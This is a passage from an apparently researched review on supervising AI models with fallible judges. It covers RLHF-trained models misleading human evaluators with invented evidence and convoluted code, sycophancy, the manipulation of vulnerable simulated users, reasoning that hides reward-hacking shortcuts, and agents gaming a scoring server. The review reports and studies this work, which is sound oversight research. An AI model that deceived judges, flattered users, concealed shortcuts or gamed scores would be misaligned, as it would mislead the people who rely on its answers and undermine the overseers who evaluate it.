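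Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern when each behaviour always produces the same record. Suppose the policy that training favours because it looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best. Then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that the amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This amount is larger for the favoured policy than for the optimal one, because the favoured policy looks better but is worse. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error or both.

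In principle, the training method could correct for what the judge doesn't see. When Lang and colleagues built the judge's exact beliefs into the method, it found the best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, a successful CUDA installation looked the same with and without error suppression, so the method could not be used to infer from the judge's choices how much the judge disliked suppression. Nobody knows a real judge's beliefs this precisely. The theory also assumes that the judge understands everything in the record. But the arithmetic depends only on a gap between how good the behaviour looks and how good it is, so it should also apply to judges who see everything but misunderstand it.

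### When mistakes become targets

Judges' mistakes reduce a model's accuracy through training, as in the worked example, only if the mistakes are systematic, the model can produce outputs that trigger them, and the judges reward those outputs at least as highly as correct work.

If the judges were instead equally likely to approve either kind of wrong answer, but still approved 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, their overall error rates on the starting model's answers would be the same as in the example. But training at β = 0.2 would give 95% correct answers, and training at β = 0.05 nearly 100%, while the false positive rate would stay at 30%. Developers therefore can't tell from the error rates they measure before training which outcome to expect.

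Experiments with automatic checkers mostly agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that random errors mainly slow learning. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%. Errors that a model could learn to trigger did far more damage. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

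The damage in those arithmetic tasks depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it at the start. Under the exponential formula, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, but one that is merely rare can still become common. If persuasive errors made up 0.1% of the starting answers instead of 10%, they would still overtake correct answers, but at β ≈ 0.016 instead of 0.056. In practice, training uses a limited number of samples, so an error that never appears in them earns no reward. More capable models can probably produce persuasive errors that weaker ones could not, so those errors would be more likely to appear in the samples.

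Final accuracy depends on how often judges approve persuasive errors. If they approved 70% of them instead of 90%, accuracy would keep rising and reach 98% at β = 0.05. At exactly 80%, it would level off at about 86%. Even at 70%, the false positive rate would rise from 25% to about 70%, because training would remove plain errors faster than persuasive ones. Errors can therefore become harder to catch even when judges prefer correct answers and accuracy keeps improving.

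The effect of training depends on how judges compare answers to the same question, not on their average across questions. Programmers who judged AI-written assertions accepted correct ones more often than incorrect ones, by an average of 23 percentage points. At β = 0.2, a gap that size would multiply the odds in favour of a correct assertion by about 3.2. But on the question about shared list elements, the gap was only 2 points, which would improve the odds by 11%.

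The formula shows which way approval pushes a model, but not how far a real one will go. Real training may not reach the optimum, and judges may learn to recognise a trick they see often. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points out that models also avoid some, but not all, of their supervisors' systematic errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a bias shared by raters can pass through the reward model into a trained model's behaviour, and notes that the size of this effect in actual RLHF systems is still unmeasured.

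## Does training make real models harder to judge?

In theory, training on approval can make a model's errors harder to catch even while the model improves. To test this on real models, researchers must have people judge outputs from before and after training, then score those judgments against reference answers. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2024 and found a large effect, but other researchers later discovered that the models in the question-answering half of the experiment had been trained on stories with most of the text missing.

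### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. They started from two small open models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. They taught the models the tasks from examples and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

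- For questions, a task-specific reward model predicted the verdicts that people in an earlier study had given on similar arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model predicted votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, the substitute for human approval described earlier.

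Then 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and 10 computing and engineering students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could read the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and none judged the same question twice. The freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them an incentive to be accurate.

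| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. Judges choosing between two answers did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model.

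Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate therefore rose because the wrong answers had become more convincing, not merely because training had removed the obvious errors. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after training, which means the result does not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain of the three, with only ten judges and a p-value of 0.049.

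### How the outputs misled people

Even before training, the question-answering model invented evidence for its wrong answers, but this evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it was more convincing. In one argument about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the judge agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a judge who checked the quotation could still choose that answer. Arguments that started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other became rarer after training, and the remaining fallacies were subtler.

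Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of a judge's tests. In one pair, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and judges found its error easily because its structure was clear. The program from after training passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops and conditions were so hard to follow that the judges relied on their own tests, and it passed all of them. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

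The reward explains much of the programming result. It favoured programs that worked on simple inputs, even if they failed on others, and the judges also tested mostly simple inputs.

As a control, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with true quality as the reward. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less than before, so it is unlikely that reinforcement learning itself caused the problem. They also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when it saw a certain trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, their probe did little better than guessing.

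### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI systems. They reran the question-answering code with the general reward model and again found that the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But in each run, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the checkpoint Wen and colleagues released from before reinforcement learning answered B 88.5% of the time.

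Chandna and colleagues then read the code and found two problems:

1. During reinforcement learning, the model saw only the opening of each passage. The code cut the text at about 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question. For 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples, it was not.
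2. The reward models never saw the passage at all. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument.

With these inputs, the reward models could learn what a convincing argument sounds like but had almost no information about whether it was true. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer either, so it could get more reward only by arguing more convincingly for a guess, and it learned to do that.

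Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper does not mention these choices, which is mostly fair. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. A reader would probably take both omissions for shorthand. The paper never mentions that the code cut the passages.

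They then repeated the experiment, giving both models the whole passage. This required replacing Llama 2, which is limited to 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of answering first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. This is strong evidence that the original result on correctness does not carry over when the model and the reward are both given the whole passage.

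Their evidence on the cause is less clear. In a further run, they kept the new model and the new prompts but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But this run showed no reward hacking, which they define here as accuracy falling while the reward rises. They nevertheless write that the two defects entirely explain the reward hacking in the original run. Their own result contradicts this, because the further run had both defects. Changing the model or the prompts must have mattered too, but they did not have the computing budget to find out which, since each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

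The new prompts may have had an effect that the comparison does not isolate. They describe a system that marks each quotation according to whether it appears word for word in the story, and they include an instruction not to trust quotations that don't. Invented quotations were one of the original model's main tactics, so this check would make the reward model harder to fool even without the full passage.

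Most importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. In their rerun, the model was right more often, but nobody measured how often people would have accepted its remaining mistakes. The worked example in the previous section showed that accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together. Suppose that judges had accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues found with the general reward model, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, undetected errors would have fallen from about 24 per 100 answers to about 20, even though judges would have missed a much larger share of the model's errors.

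### The reply, and what remains of the result

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They describe their trained models as model organisms, which are models built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. The flaws in the reward were therefore part of the design. However, they did not prompt the models to deceive, fine-tune them on deception or explicitly reward it. They argue that a training method should not count as intentionally producing bad behaviour just because its reward can be exploited.

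They also defend the set-up as realistic. They point out that common training software cuts long texts short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full-length ones, even if the leading developers can. They meant a reward model without the passage to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. They concede that intentionality is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

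The part about human judges is only partly convincing. People short of time do approve arguments they have not checked, but the judges in the human study had enough time, at three minutes, to search the passage for a quotation. In the earlier research that Wen and colleagues say they followed, judges could not read the story but had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opposing debater. A reward model with neither the story nor any such help represents a weaker judge than the people in either study.

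The appeal to model organisms is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which contrasts its results with deliberately induced deception and describes the behaviour as one that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Developers who can avoid it do not normally cut away the evidence in more than 85% of training examples, so the paper does not establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect, let alone that the effect is as large as the table suggests.

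Nobody has challenged the finding that human judges who had the passage accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. In one respect, the defects make this finding more striking, since the models were trained against a reward computed without the passage, yet their arguments also worked on people who had it. The question-answering experiment shows what happens when neither the judge nor the model can find the truth and only persuasiveness earns reward. Some hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks may be like that, but in others the model will know the answer and the judge won't, and the experiment provides little evidence about those.

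The programming result holds up better, although nobody has rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward in that experiment was deliberately crude, and it matched the real judges' verdicts fairly closely.

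Both sides agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this is clearly true in theory and that the problem has already appeared in production systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the annotator feedback used in standard RLHF.

### Sycophancy and paid annotators

The best evidence that annotators' preferences lead to a particular fault is for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants of the time. The assistants judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely asked whether they were sure.

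Sharma and colleagues then looked for the source of sycophancy in human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. Training can amplify systematic errors like this, but when the researchers optimised outputs against a reward model, only some forms of sycophancy increased. Models were also sycophantic to some degree before reinforcement learning began, so annotators' preferences cannot be the only cause.

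The paid workers who made these comparisons had also written the prompts and held the conversations, so they were partly in a user's position, judging replies to their own opinions. They had more reason to enjoy the flattery than an annotator reading a stranger's conversation would.

Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence up to early 2026 as mostly observational. Studies found more sycophancy after RLHF but often could not separate the effects of the reward and the optimisation method. The study by Sharma and colleagues also only partly answers whether people can see through sycophantic responses. Wen and colleagues point out that its main experiments used natural prompts, but that in its human studies the researchers explicitly instructed the model to deceive.

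Newer measurements suggest that the problem outlasted those early assistants. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved manipulation or deception. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would reinforce sycophancy.

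### Feedback from users

A developer can instruct paid annotators, test them on questions with known answers and dismiss those who do badly. Wen and colleagues, for example, dropped candidates who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. Users get no instructions and choose when to rate an answer. They often ask about matters that nobody else can check, such as a quarrel with a relative, and they have a stake in the answer. Users do know what they wanted, and unlike annotators they find out whether the advice worked, but usually only after they have rated it.

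Some users who give flattery a thumbs-up may just want encouragement, so the rating is not always a sign of a weak judge. By the rough test given earlier, the judge was weak if they would withdraw their approval after learning what the answer left out, such as an obvious flaw in the business plan it praised.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

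The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had explained more briefly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports a test of the update with only the user ratings removed. OpenAI also lists fresher data and changes to the model's memory among the possible causes, and calls its assessment early. User feedback is therefore a plausible but unproven cause.

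OpenAI had several chances to notice before the release:

| Source of evidence | What OpenAI learned from it |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of behaviour and ability | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch a problem created by the training, because both relied on the same kind of evidence. If users reward agreeable answers during training, they will probably also reward them in a trial. The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem, but they had only an impression that something was wrong, while the numbers were favourable, and nobody explicitly reported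 sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

The episode only partly supports the idea that training makes models harder to judge. The tests and ratings did not reveal the problem with the update, but two days of wider use did. An agreeable answer may look fine on its own, but anyone who sees enough of them will notice the pattern. Misleading behaviour that appears in fewer conversations would be harder to notice.

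In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, only some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. At that rate, someone reviewing 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products. Paid annotators who only read transcripts give a model less opportunity for such manipulation, because their approval does not depend on their own weaknesses in the same way.

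### Training for correctness alone

If rewarding approval makes errors more persuasive, developers could instead reward correct answers wherever a program can check them. This removes the model's incentive to please a judge, but also its incentive to write clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model on school-level mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and its solutions became harder for people to check. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these heavily optimised solutions as they did checking less optimised ones.

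Kirchner and colleagues restored some of the clarity by also training the model to convince a smaller model, which checked its work. At the same time, they trained the smaller model to resist solutions designed to fool it. People then judged the solutions more accurately, but the larger model was less accurate than it would have been if trained for correctness alone.

The control experiment by Wen and colleagues, which rewarded only true quality, partly fits this picture. For questions, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the argument. The trained model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and many judges marked themselves as unsure. For programs, the judges became more confident and better calibrated. The results may differ because a model can improve its answers without improving its arguments, whereas a program is itself the answer.

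Giving an unconvincing argument for a right answer is safer than persuading the judge of a wrong one, but it makes the judge less useful, because a judge who can't follow the solution has to reject good work or accept it on trust. This matters more now than it did in 2024, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become a standard part of training. The First Proof referees complained that AI-written proofs spelled out routine steps and passed quickly over the hard ones. One might expect this from models that had learned to get results without learning to explain them, but nobody has traced this pattern to a particular kind of training.

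### Penalties on a model's reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour that the answer would not reveal. They may also want to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, meaning a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, by applying a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning too.

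*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. Of these, 89 appeared in the reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. Mentioned shortcuts therefore fell by about a tenth, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

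The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

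Training can also unintentionally make a model's written reasoning misleading. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models learned to take shortcuts during training. When the researchers added a KL penalty, a standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, the models still took shortcuts, but their reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem properly. This is possibly because the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so a penalty that keeps the text close to its style also discourages mentioning it. Developers who want to keep reading a model's reasoning may therefore have to exempt it from penalties unrelated to honesty.

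## Can a model learn more than its judge knows?

A judge's mistakes harm a model only if the model learns them, and a capable model may not learn them. It may already understand the task better than the judge does, so the labels may only need to show it which task people want done. In that case, weak judges could still train strong, well-behaved models.

The judge in the earlier example is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A model that learned this judge's most common verdict on each kind of question would be right 75% of the time, like a very large panel of such judges. To do better, the model has to use its own knowledge to answer some questions differently from the judge's labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge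 the other lacks. For example, a model that is 60% accurate might reach 75% after training on labels from one that is 70% accurate.

### Small models in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They had no model far beyond human ability to experiment on, so they let small language models stand in for human judges and large ones for the systems that people may one day have to supervise. For each task they took three steps:

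1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This model, the supervisor, then labelled new examples and made mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, meaning how well it could do the task.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

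The student's score is the share of the gap it closes between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and training on correct labels would have brought it to 90%, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct labels, and any score above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalisation.

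The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different margins:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
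| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

The third task, reward modeling, is the closest to RLHF and had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

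Their most successful remedy rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor's label contradicted it, which made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The remedy helped little, or did harm, when the student was only slightly more capable than the supervisor.

Copying the labels' mistakes was a problem. When the gap was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 points more of the gap on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and recover none of the gap. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

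### When a student is certain to beat its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

All three quantities are average squared differences between scores. The supervisor can make any mistakes at all, but the theorem requires four things of the task and the student:

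- The labels are numbers, and the student learns by minimising squared error.
- If the student could learn either of two scoring rules, it could also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network.
- The correct scoring rule is one that the student could learn.
- The student finds the rule that best fits the supervisor's labels across all possible examples.

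The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. In it, each scoring rule is a point, and the rules the student could learn form a region without dents. The student ends up at the point in that region nearest to the supervisor. Because the correct rule also lies in the region, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct rule meet at 90 degrees or more. The squared distance from the supervisor to the correct rule is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

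For example, suppose a grader scores each answer by its true quality, but adds a point if it is long and subtracts one if it is short. The grader's average squared error is 1. If length is unrelated to quality, a student that can represent quality but not length fits the scores best by learning true quality. It then has no error, and its average squared difference from the grader's scores is 1. A more capable student that can represent both quality and length will fit the grader's scores exactly and make all the same mistakes.

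Researchers can measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but this isn't enough to confirm an improvement, because the theorem's third condition is a claim about those answers. Charikar and colleagues relax this condition to allow a correct rule that the student can only approximate, and they also allow limited data. Both changes add error terms, and halving the one from limited data takes 16 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error and warns that the result does not guarantee a significant gain for every weak supervisor.

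### Recovering nearly the whole gap

Some later methods recover nearly all of the performance gap on particular tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports recovering up to 100% of it for some models in mathematics, with a method that improves both the labels and the choice of questions. Removing wrong labels was not enough, because it could lower the quality of the remaining questions.

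Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to read the supervisor's internal activations and predict whether each label was right. They then trained students only on the labels it trusted most. The network learned from one set of questions with known answers and worked on other sets in the same format, but it did worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Averaged over five multiple-choice tests, a supervisor with 1 billion parameters was right 43.1% of the time. The results for a student with 13 billion were:

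| Student's training | Accuracy | Gap recovered, from the untrained student | Gap recovered, from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the figures in the third column. The last column applies the measure that Burns and colleagues used, on which the student scores 81% before any training. A high score on that measure may therefore mostly reflect what the student could already do. Existing ability may have helped the early results too, since Burns and colleagues found that giving their largest models five correct examples in the prompt often worked about as well as training them.

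The word "weak" can also mislead, because it sometimes refers only to a model's size. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained on mathematics with the help of a smaller specialist rose from 38.9% to 56.5% on the hardest part of GPQA. That was above the specialist's 51.8%, but the specialist had been well ahead of the student before the training.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents did better on this problem than human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the task of predicting which chat response people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimated how likely the supervisor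 was to be wrong on each example and combined this estimate with the student's own prediction.

These methods did not always carry over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also applied the method that had reached 78% to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own preferences well enough, and they tested only one method.

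The agents also had help that a human supervisor of a superhuman system would lack. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored each one against those labels. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified entries that gamed the mathematics and coding tasks. But even an honest agent chose its methods using scores that could only be computed with the correct labels.

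According to the summary of the field in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026), weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap. Near-complete recovery is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens reliably on a new task.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Another approach is to ask the judge an easier question. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such answers to estimate a model's accuracy when no single expert could grade its work.

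Their method applies to questions with K options, each belonging to a different specialist. A randomly chosen specialist says whether the option in his or her field is correct. If it is, the researchers have the answer. If not, they have ruled out one option, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A model's wrong answer will therefore match the ruled-out option once in every K − 1 cases on average. If the model avoids that option a share q of the time, its estimated accuracy is

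(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is right about 70% of the time. Labels that only rule out one option carry less information than full answers, so the same precision requires more of them, by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy, where K is the number of options. The factor is about 3.9 in this example, but 71 for a model that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options.

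In tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 300 of these labels gave an average estimate of 92.7% on a set of medical questions, the same as the score from the full answer key. On the broader test MMLU-Pro, the average was 77%, against 78% from the key, but estimates from single runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining ruled-out options with some full answers made the estimates much steadier. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and those agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

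However, no specialists took part. The researchers generated the labels from answer keys, so every rejection was correct. With four options, if specialists wrongly rejected the right answer 10% of the time when it fell in their field, a perfect model would appear to be 90% accurate. A more worrying mistake would be for specialists to accept the persuasive wrong answers that the model gives, because the method would then count those answers as right. Splitting a question among experts reduces how much each has to know, but each can still be a weak judge within their own field.

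### Weak models as critics

A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still notice that it skips a condition or ignores a special case. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. This improved the strong model's accuracy on all three tests:

| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak model's critique |
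|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

On the mathematics test, the critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself. But the test had just 60 problems, so the improvement was two more problems solved.

Jin and colleagues did not test a strong model that revised its answers without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. Their IFEval results with deliberately bad critiques suggest this. When the strong model had 16 attempts and any right answer counted as a success, it scored 77.8% alone, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with critiques picked because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. But on GPQA, the worst critiques eliminated the gain, with the model scoring 83.3% compared with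 83.8% alone.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to give, without a critique, the answers they would have given with one. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. These results show that weak critics can supply useful suggestions. But the method still depends on reference answers to select which suggestions to learn from, because it keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct.

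### From small models to people

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human judges. The first is that future models, which learn from human writing, will probably be very good at predicting what people think. The large models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models, so they were like the student in the earlier example that cannot represent length.

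Researchers who study how to get a model to report what it knows distinguish a direct translator, which reports what the model believes, from a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. Both give the same answer when the judge is right, but the simulator fits the labels better when the judge is wrong, so training favours it. Researchers hope the model will learn to be a translator anyway, because that is simpler or closer to what it already does. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* explains that this may fail for errors such as sycophancy, because "agree with the user" is also simple and fits many of the labels.

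The same paper tests a remedy: describe the judge's weakness during training, then ask the model to answer as if for a better judge. The researchers trained a small model to mark sums right or wrong, rewarding it for agreeing with the user's answer even when that answer was wrong. After ordinary training, the model accepted 48% of wrong sums. When each training example also stated how easily the judge was swayed, and the final test described a judge who could not be swayed, the average fell to 22%. The remedy worked in six of nine runs, but the researchers could describe the judge's weakness only because they had built it into the training themselves.

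The other reason for caution is that the large models were probably trained on human discussions of similar tasks, so they had already learned what good answers look like. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence against this worry when they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. Those models still did much better than AlexNet.

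Experiments with human supervisors are rarer. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, first trained large models on flawed examples written by small ones. The large models outperformed the small ones but did much worse than they would have with correct examples. Further training on the small models' comparisons, the kind of feedback used in RLHF, added little or nothing. Preventing overoptimisation required a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, which also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes it had copied. Using the comparisons to replace bad examples with the model's own answers, then training again, worked better. This method also did better when people working under time limits wrote the examples and made the comparisons. Hurried people are a more realistic test than small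 models, but their task was ordinary instruction-following, for which reference answers existed.

Without reference answers, nobody can calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a model trained on the judge's labels disagrees with the judge on 20. The model could be right on all 100 questions, if the disagreements are the judge's 20 mistakes, or on only 60, if they are all questions the judge got right. In both cases the judge would see 20 disagreements and, believing their own answers, would probably think the model was wrong each time. Better labels, for instance from judges who have heard two AI systems debate, would narrow this range but not eliminate it.

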